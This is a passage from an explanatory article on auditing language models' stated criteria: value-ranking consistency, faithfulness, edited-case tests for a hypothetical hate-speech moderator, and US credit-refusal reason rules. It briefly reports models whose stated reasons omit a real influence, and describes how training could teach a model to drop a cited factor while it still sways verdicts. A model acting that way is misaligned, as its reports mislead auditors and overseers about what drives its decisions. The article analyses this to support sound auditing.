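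Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested consistency using seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty, liberty and physical care. Five models, all with reasoning off, read pairs of one-sentence situations that each violated a different principle, and chose the morally worse one. The seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of situations, ranging from more to less severe, and showed every pair in both orders, so the five models produced 60 sets of choices.

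They read the probability of each choice directly from the model, so they didn't need repeated runs. A set passed the weakest test if a single ranking predicted the more probable choice in every pair. The strictest test also required each of those choices to have a probability of at least 90%. A third test allowed the model to switch between several rankings.

| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
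|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time | 36 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | 8 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 |

The 36 sets are more impressive than they may seem, because a set would pass the weakest test only $7!/2^{21}$ of the time, or about once in 400, if the model's preference in each pair were a coin toss.

But swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical care fell from first place to second-last. If the principles always appear in the same order, even a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and swapping the options will reverse it.

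Averaging hid all this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For three of those four, the ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Suppose, for example, that a model judges unfairness worse than disloyalty 90% of the time when unfairness comes first and 20% when it comes second. The average is 55%, so fairness ranks higher, although the order of the options had far more influence than either principle.

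A ranking can reasonably change with the situation, since a serious betrayal may be worse than a trivial unfairness. People had also rated the violations of physical care as worse than those of loyalty in all six sets, so the averaged ranking may partly reflect how bad the examples were. But a ranking shouldn't depend on which option comes first, so a researcher who asks for ranked criteria should report how often shuffling the options changes the top criterion, as well as the average rank.

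### Short answers and long ones

Criteria attached to a one-word stance may not match what the same model emphasises in an essay. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the two in five families of small models, using 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status, which sets values such as honesty and courage against others such as privacy and independence.

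For short answers, the models only chose an action. Nair and Wang treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and rated the values with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of online team games. For long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values they preferred. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier scored higher.

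The two sets of scores correlated only weakly. Further training to follow instructions and human preferences generally helped, but only a little. The weak correlation may exaggerate the inconsistency, because the researchers inferred the values from choices in one case and from the order of arguments in the other. Two imperfect measures of the same preferences would also correlate weakly.

The comparison among long answers avoids that problem because it used the same method throughout. Preferences from answers with 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched those from answers with 5. So answer length seems to affect which values rank highest, at least in small models from 2024. If people will read a model's long answers, researchers should collect criteria for those as well as for its one-word stances.

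### When another criterion outweighs the first

A model's stance most often changes because something else mattered more, and none of these comparisons accounts for that. Suppose that, to a model, privacy counts 3 points against letting an employer read staff emails and security counts 2 points for it. The model will disagree. At a nuclear power station, security might count 5 points, and the model will agree, even though it applied the same standard of privacy with the same weight.

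Madur's data contain a similar case. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V3.1 judged that stealing food is permissible for an unemployed parent whose children hadn't eaten for two days and for a working-class parent whose pay was late, but not for a middle-class professional who simply doesn't pay. Madur's measure counts this as inconsistency between social groups, but the three people differ in need as well as in class. A model whose answers depended only on need could give the same judgments.

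Competing criteria may also make a stance less stable. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tentatively suggests that models give steady answers when they can settle on a single norm for a scenario. Rewording barely changed the answers in scenarios where a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing.

To test a standard fairly, a researcher needs pairs of statements in which nothing else could have outweighed it. One way is to make the criterion matter more in the second statement without strengthening anything on the other side:

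> A. Employers should be allowed to read emails that staff send from their work accounts.
>
> B. Employers should be allowed to read emails that staff send from their personal accounts.

Privacy counts more heavily against B. Let *F* be the balance of all the other considerations in favour of a statement, *p* the amount of privacy at stake and *w* the weight that the model gives privacy. The support for the statement is then

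$$S = F - wp$$

If *w* is positive, $p_B > p_A$ and $F_B \le F_A$, then $S_B$ is lower than $S_A$, whatever the weights are. A model can consistently agree with both statements, disagree with both, or agree only with A. If it agrees only with B, it isn't applying privacy as a standard here.

The difficult condition is $F_B \le F_A$. Someone could object that an employee who leaks secrets would use a personal account, which gives the employer more reason to read it. Adding "when they suspect nobody of wrongdoing" to both statements would help address this objection. Two people should look for such objections before giving the model the pair, because afterwards it is easy to invent an excuse for any answer.

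Both statements should also raise about the same number of considerations. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), models that judged whether a scenario broke a rule were more lenient when the rule was part of a set than when it appeared alone. A criterion may likewise carry less weight when there are many others. Half of the pairs should use the wording "should not be allowed", so that a general tendency to agree isn't mistaken for a standard.

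A single run of each statement can show the forbidden pattern by chance. If a model disagrees with each statement in 80% of runs, a random run of A and a random run of B will show the pattern $0.8 \times 0.2 = 16\%$ of the time. The researcher should run each statement many times and check whether the share of runs supporting B is reliably higher than the share supporting A.

### Why consistency and faithfulness come apart

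A model could give "fairness" as its criterion for every stance about pay, taxes and exam grades, and still give the same stances when the facts make those arrangements unfair. Its stated criteria would overlap perfectly even though fairness never influenced its answers. Training can produce this kind of consistency. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that became more decisive and consistent after training on moral arguments, but also accepted users' framing more often and did worse at identifying the morals of fables.

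Models can also give stable but wrong answers outside ethics. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models that selected genes from experimental data usually returned the same list each time, but some of those lists shared no genes with the statistically correct one.

In the opposite case, a model's criteria vary between runs but are faithful each time. Suppose a model reasons before it answers a question about overtime. In one run, its reasoning focuses on burnout and leads to "disagree". In the next, it focuses on missed family dinners and leads to the same stance. "Burnout" and "family" could then both be faithful, although the two lists of criteria have nothing in common.

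If the model gives its stance immediately, the runs are identical up to that point, so different things can't have influenced the stance in different runs. But several considerations may have influenced it in every run, and each list may be incomplete without being false because it names only some of them, as in the example with six considerations.

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency necessary for faithfulness, but by self-consistency they mean that an explanation fits how the model responds to its input. A model that names burnout in one run and family in another can still be self-consistent in this sense, if each consideration affected the run in which the model named it.

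### What inconsistency proves about a standard

Inconsistency across related answers is much stronger evidence against the claim that a model applies a criterion as a general standard than against the claim that the criterion influenced one answer. The amount of inconsistency needed to reject a general standard depends on what the model claimed. One repeatable exception is enough to reject an absolute rule. For example, GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures in the dilemma about the car would be rejected as an absolute rule if the model reliably swerved once the victims' genders were swapped.

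A criterion such as "privacy, against" describes only a tendency, so one contrary pair can't refute it. But if the model reliably shows more support for the more intrusive option in many pairs, on subjects from email to medical records, then it does not apply privacy as a general standard, however often it lists the word. If its support doesn't change at all, it may not be applying the standard either, unless it rejects nearly every statement in the test and its support therefore has no room to fall.

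Some patterns support only a narrower conclusion. If the model favors privacy at work but not within families, "privacy" is too broad a name for its standard, and "privacy from employers" may be accurate. If its stances follow the expected pattern but the criteria it lists keep changing, the stances are still evidence that it uses the standard, and only the lists are unreliable as a record of it.

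Even if a model's stances on related statements show that it does not apply a privacy standard consistently, privacy may still have influenced the stance for which it first cited "privacy". Only editing that original case can test this.

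## Auditing a model's outputs with its stated criteria

A model may make thousands of decisions a day, too many for an auditor to edit the facts of every case. Criteria are easy to collect for all of them and easier to analyze than free text. An auditor can count how often a model gives "threat" as a reason for removing a post, search for every decision that cites someone's religion, compare posts about different groups, and see what changes when a new version of the model comes out. Someone would first have to read and label written reasons to use them this way, which takes time and adds errors.

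### Which questions the criteria can answer

| Audit question | What the criteria alone can support |
|---|---|
| Did the model state a criterion that it shouldn't use? | An answer for the outputs the auditor collected |
| Did the stated criteria change after an update? | An answer, if the prompt and the grouping stayed the same |
| Which outputs should people examine first? | A reasonable guess |
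| Did a stated criterion influence the decisions? | No answer without edited cases |
| Did some other factor play no part? | No answer without many edited cases |

A stated criterion can be improper even if it had no effect on the model's stance. For example, a platform that tells people it removed their posts because of their religion has a problem, even if religion didn't influence the model.

Auditors are most likely to go wrong on the last row, because it is easy to mistake a search that finds nothing for evidence of no influence. In the hiring experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, six of the seven models cited applicants' Spanish often enough that a reader could have noticed its influence. The seventh, QwQ-32B, favoured applicants with better Spanish by 4 percentage points but rarely cited it. An auditor who searched the explanations for "Spanish" might have concluded that it didn't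 influence QwQ-32B.

Using the stated criteria to choose which outputs to examine first has a similar weakness. People who read only the decisions with suspicious criteria will miss bad decisions whose criteria look reasonable, so they should also read a random sample.

### An audit from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a social media platform uses a language model to judge whether posts are hateful. The platform wants to replace version 1 of the model with version 2, which an auditor must examine first. The model's input is each post together with its author's profile line, such as "Catholic, mum of two". All figures in this example are invented.

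The auditor writes down these questions before seeing any results. Does version 2 ever cite the author's religion? How do its criteria differ from version 1's? Do its most common criteria influence its verdicts? Does the author's religion influence its verdicts, whether or not the model cites it?

The platform also has to say which influences are improper. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic influence a "bias" and leave open whether it is wrong, because that depends on the task. For example, an author's background can legitimately matter when their group has reclaimed a slur. Suppose this platform decides that an author's religion should never count, and that an effect of 2 percentage points would be serious enough to delay the update.

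Both versions then judge the same 10,000 randomly chosen posts, each in a fresh conversation. For each post, they give a verdict, up to three ranked criteria and a one-sentence reason. They also judge 1,000 of the posts with the platform's usual prompt to check whether asking for criteria changes the verdicts.

Next, the auditor merges near-synonyms, with the criteria from both versions mixed together and the version numbers hidden. Grouping each version separately could put "rudeness" with "tone" for one version and with "insult" for the other, which would look like a change in the model. These are the results for the posts that each version judged hateful:

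| Criterion | Version 1 (2,000 posts) | Version 2 (2,400 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Slur | 41% | 36% |
| Dehumanising language | 22% | 19% |
| Incitement | 15% | 14% |
| Tone | 9% | 27% |
| Author's religion | 6 posts | 5 posts |

Version 2 cites tone three times as often, which may be because it describes the same posts differently or because it flags different posts. To find out, the auditor looks at the 1,900 posts that both versions judged hateful, where the share citing tone rises only from 9% to 12%. But version 2 cites tone for 420 of the 500 posts that it alone judged hateful. The increase therefore comes mostly from changed verdicts, so the auditor reads those 500 posts first. The auditor also reads the five posts for which the author's religion is cited, in case the grouping confused the author's religion with that of the people the post attacks.

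To test whether the criteria influenced the verdicts, the auditor picks 200 random posts for each of three criteria that version 2 ranked first. One rewritten copy of each post removes the feature the criterion refers to, for example by making the same point politely. A control copy changes about as many words but keeps the feature.

| First criterion | Verdict changed when the feature was removed | Verdict changed in the control |
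|---|---|---|
| Slur | 71% | 7% |
| Tone | 64% | 8% |
| Incitement | 12% | 9% |

Tone clearly influences version 2, so the model seems to be treating some rude posts as hateful. The 3-point gap for incitement is harder to interpret, because with 200 posts it could easily be chance. The incitement criterion may have no effect, or slurs in the same posts may have been enough for the verdict on their own, as the ice was in Nina's case. Removing incitement and slurs together would help distinguish these explanations.

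The auditor also checks consistency by submitting 500 posts several times each and by comparing verdicts on pairs of posts that differ only in how openly they call for violence.

### How many cases the edits need

The influence of the author's religion is harder to test, because the auditor is looking for something the criteria probably omit. Suppose the auditor takes 300 random posts, changes the religion in the profile line, and runs both copies often enough to rule out chance. None of the verdicts change. If the true share of posts affected is *p*, the probability of finding none in 300 independent tests is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest share that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, comes from

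$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

So religion could still affect about 1% of verdicts. On a platform that judges a million posts a day, that is 10,000 verdicts.

Even this limit holds only if the tests are independent and detect every real influence. Ten edits to each of 30 posts are not 300 independent tests, because if religion doesn't affect the model's stance in one version of a post, it probably won't in the others. If the edits reveal only half of the real influences, the limit doubles to about 2%.

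A different approach is to measure the average effect across many posts, with a single run of each copy. As Arcuschin and colleagues did, the auditor looks only at the pairs with different verdicts, and compares how many posts the model judged hateful only with a Muslim author and how many only with a Catholic one. This comparison is known as McNemar's test. If *d* is the share of pairs with different verdicts and *δ* is the effect, the number of pairs needed is roughly

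$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\, d}{\delta^2}$$

The two *z* values set the test's false alarm rate and its chance of detecting a real effect. For rates of 5% and 80%, they are 1.96 and 0.84.

The loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues gives a realistic value for *d*. An effect of 3.7 points over 2,500 pairs means that about 92 more decisions flipped in one direction than in the other. From the p-value they report, about 350 decisions must have flipped in total, or 14% of the pairs. With *d* at 14%, an auditor would need these numbers of pairs:

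| Effect | Testing one feature | Testing twenty features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 440 | 840 |
| 3 points | 1,220 | 2,320 |
| 2 points | 2,750 | 5,230 |
| 1 point | 11,000 | 20,900 |

An auditor who tests twenty harmless features at the 5% level should expect one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by twenty makes a false alarm unlikely, but it also makes each effect harder to detect, which is why the numbers in the last column are higher. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of pairs needed.

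Arcuschin and colleagues saved about a third of their model calls by testing in stages. They began with a small sample, roughly doubled it at each stage, and stopped early if an attribute had a clear effect or almost no chance of reaching significance. Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive, so they required much stronger evidence at the early stages.

The auditor of the hate speech model is looking for an effect of 2 points from one feature and therefore runs 2,750 pairs. Version 2 judges 165 posts hateful only with the Muslim author and 140 only with the Catholic one, a difference of 0.9 points. The main findings could then read like this:

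Version 2 judged 500 posts hateful that version 1 did not, and cited tone for 420 of them. Where it ranked tone first, a politer rewording changed the verdict in 64% of cases, while a rewording that kept the tone changed it in 8%. Version 2 cited the author's religion for 5 posts. In 2,750 paired tests, changing the author from Catholic to Muslim raised the share of hateful verdicts by 0.9 percentage points (95% interval: −0.3 to 2.2), so we can't rule out an effect of about 2 points. We did not test other religions.

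Neither the criteria nor the edits can support the conclusion that religion has no influence. The platform can either decide whether an effect of up to 2 points is acceptable or pay for more tests.

### How criteria can mislead an auditor

Some criteria are too general to be wrong. If the model cites "harmful content" for every post it judges hateful, the criteria counts will look stable from one version to the next, and a search for improper criteria will find none. An auditor should treat these verdicts as unexplained and report how many there are.

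A fixed list of criteria can hide the factor that matters. Suppose the platform had made the model choose from "slur", "dehumanising language", "incitement" and "stereotype". Version 2 would have had to put its 420 rude posts under one of these, perhaps "dehumanising language". The auditor would then have seen an apparent rise in serious abuse, when the model had become stricter about manners. An "other" field helps only if the model uses it, so the auditor should rebuild the list from freely worded criteria after every update.

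Training can also make the criteria look better without improving the decisions. A developer who knows that auditors search the criteria for the author's religion could penalise the model for citing it. The model could avoid the penalty by leaving out the word, and the count would fall from five posts to zero while religion influenced the verdicts as much as before. This could happen without anyone intending to deceive, if the people who rate the model's answers simply prefer respectable reasons. Cheah and colleagues' training method is less vulnerable to this because it rewarded a mention only when the feature had changed the answer. Auditors can reduce the risk by keeping their edited cases secret and writing new ones for each audit.

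Finally, Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that people often find a model's explanations convincing even when its answer is wrong, which may make them worse at noticing errors. Stated criteria could make this worse in an audit, because a chart showing "slur, 36%" looks like a measurement of what causes the verdicts. Labelling the chart "criteria the model stated" would be more accurate. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that an expert may spot flawed reasoning that convinces everyone else. Similarly, when reading individual verdicts, a moderator who knows a community may recognise a reclaimed slur where another moderator would accept the model's "slur" label.

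### Judging explanations by the action they support

Because faithfulness is hard to establish, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should also judge explanations by their *actionability*, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. Their examples include making technical explanations easier to understand, giving decision-makers arguments to weigh, and helping developers, regulators and affected users examine and contest automated decisions.

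They explicitly reject treating this as a reason to stop worrying about faithfulness. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and call actionability a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it. They add that in fully autonomous systems with high stakes, a model's explanations are insufficient without stronger guarantees and monitoring.

Their position is in some tension with their other claim, that these explanations are valuable for raising considerations for people to evaluate and not for revealing how the model reached its conclusion. The two claims seem to fit together best if they apply to different actions. A moderator who sees "threat" can check whether the post contains one. The word is useful for that even if it had no influence on the model, much as Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights could help people decide which answers to trust.

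Anyone trying to change the model's verdicts needs to know which criteria affect them. If a developer rewrites the model's instructions because it keeps citing "incitement", but incitement has no effect on its verdicts, the change may achieve nothing. People who appeal a verdict have the same problem. Someone who argues that their post wasn't a threat is wasting the appeal if the model was reacting to their swearing.

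Usefulness also needs testing, and Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest comparing people's decisions with and without the explanations. The platform could give moderators a set of verdicts, some of them deliberately wrong, and show the criteria to only half of the moderators. If the criteria save time but the moderators who see them catch fewer of the wrong verdicts, which a satisfaction survey would not show, the criteria are useful only in a very narrow sense.

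### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit

US law already requires short, true reasons for one kind of decision, the refusal of credit. Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days to notify an applicant it has refused. The notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low, which would be as vague as a model citing "harmful content".

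The reasons described in the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, are a lot like criteria. A lender can write only "length of residence", without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason, and it must disclose the real factor even if the applicant won't see the connection, as with "age of automobile". In language-model terms, the commentary prohibits both stating criteria that had no effect and omitting important influences.

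Lenders with a scoring system can calculate the reasons. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who just passed or scored slightly higher. With invented figures:

| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Existing debts | 30 | 33 | 3 |

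The main reasons are length of residence and time in the current job. A language model has no such table of points, so if it refuses a loan and writes "existing debts", the lender has no calculation to check that against. The lender could get some evidence by editing the application and asking again, but it is unclear whether a regulator would accept this as a way of finding the principal reasons. Having a language model write the notice for a scoring system's decision wouldn't solve the problem, because the reasons would still have to come from the score.

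The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concerned notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In a later circular, the CFPB (2023) considered whether lenders that use AI can choose from its checklist of sample reasons when none accurately describes the real reason, which is the fixed-list problem again. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). But the duty itself comes from the regulation, and the commentary still requires accurate reasons, so a checklist item that doesn't fit the refusal would not comply.

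The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. The most important one for auditors removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful for disproportionately harming a protected group, even unintentionally. This may shift weight from unequal refusal rates alone to evidence about what influenced individual decisions. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit that two organisations filed against the amendments on 29 October, so they could still be overturned.

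Bank supervisors have added little on explanations from language models. Their revised guidance on model risk, from April 2026, leaves out generative AI, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The framework covers credit decisions but sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The advocacy group Better Markets objects that it doesn't address the risk that AI will refuse creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports. The group wants an explanation for every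 adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct any mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This approach doesn't rely on the model's own account of its reasons, and applicants can check whether a figure for income or debt is right. But a complete list of the data doesn't show which item led to the refusal.
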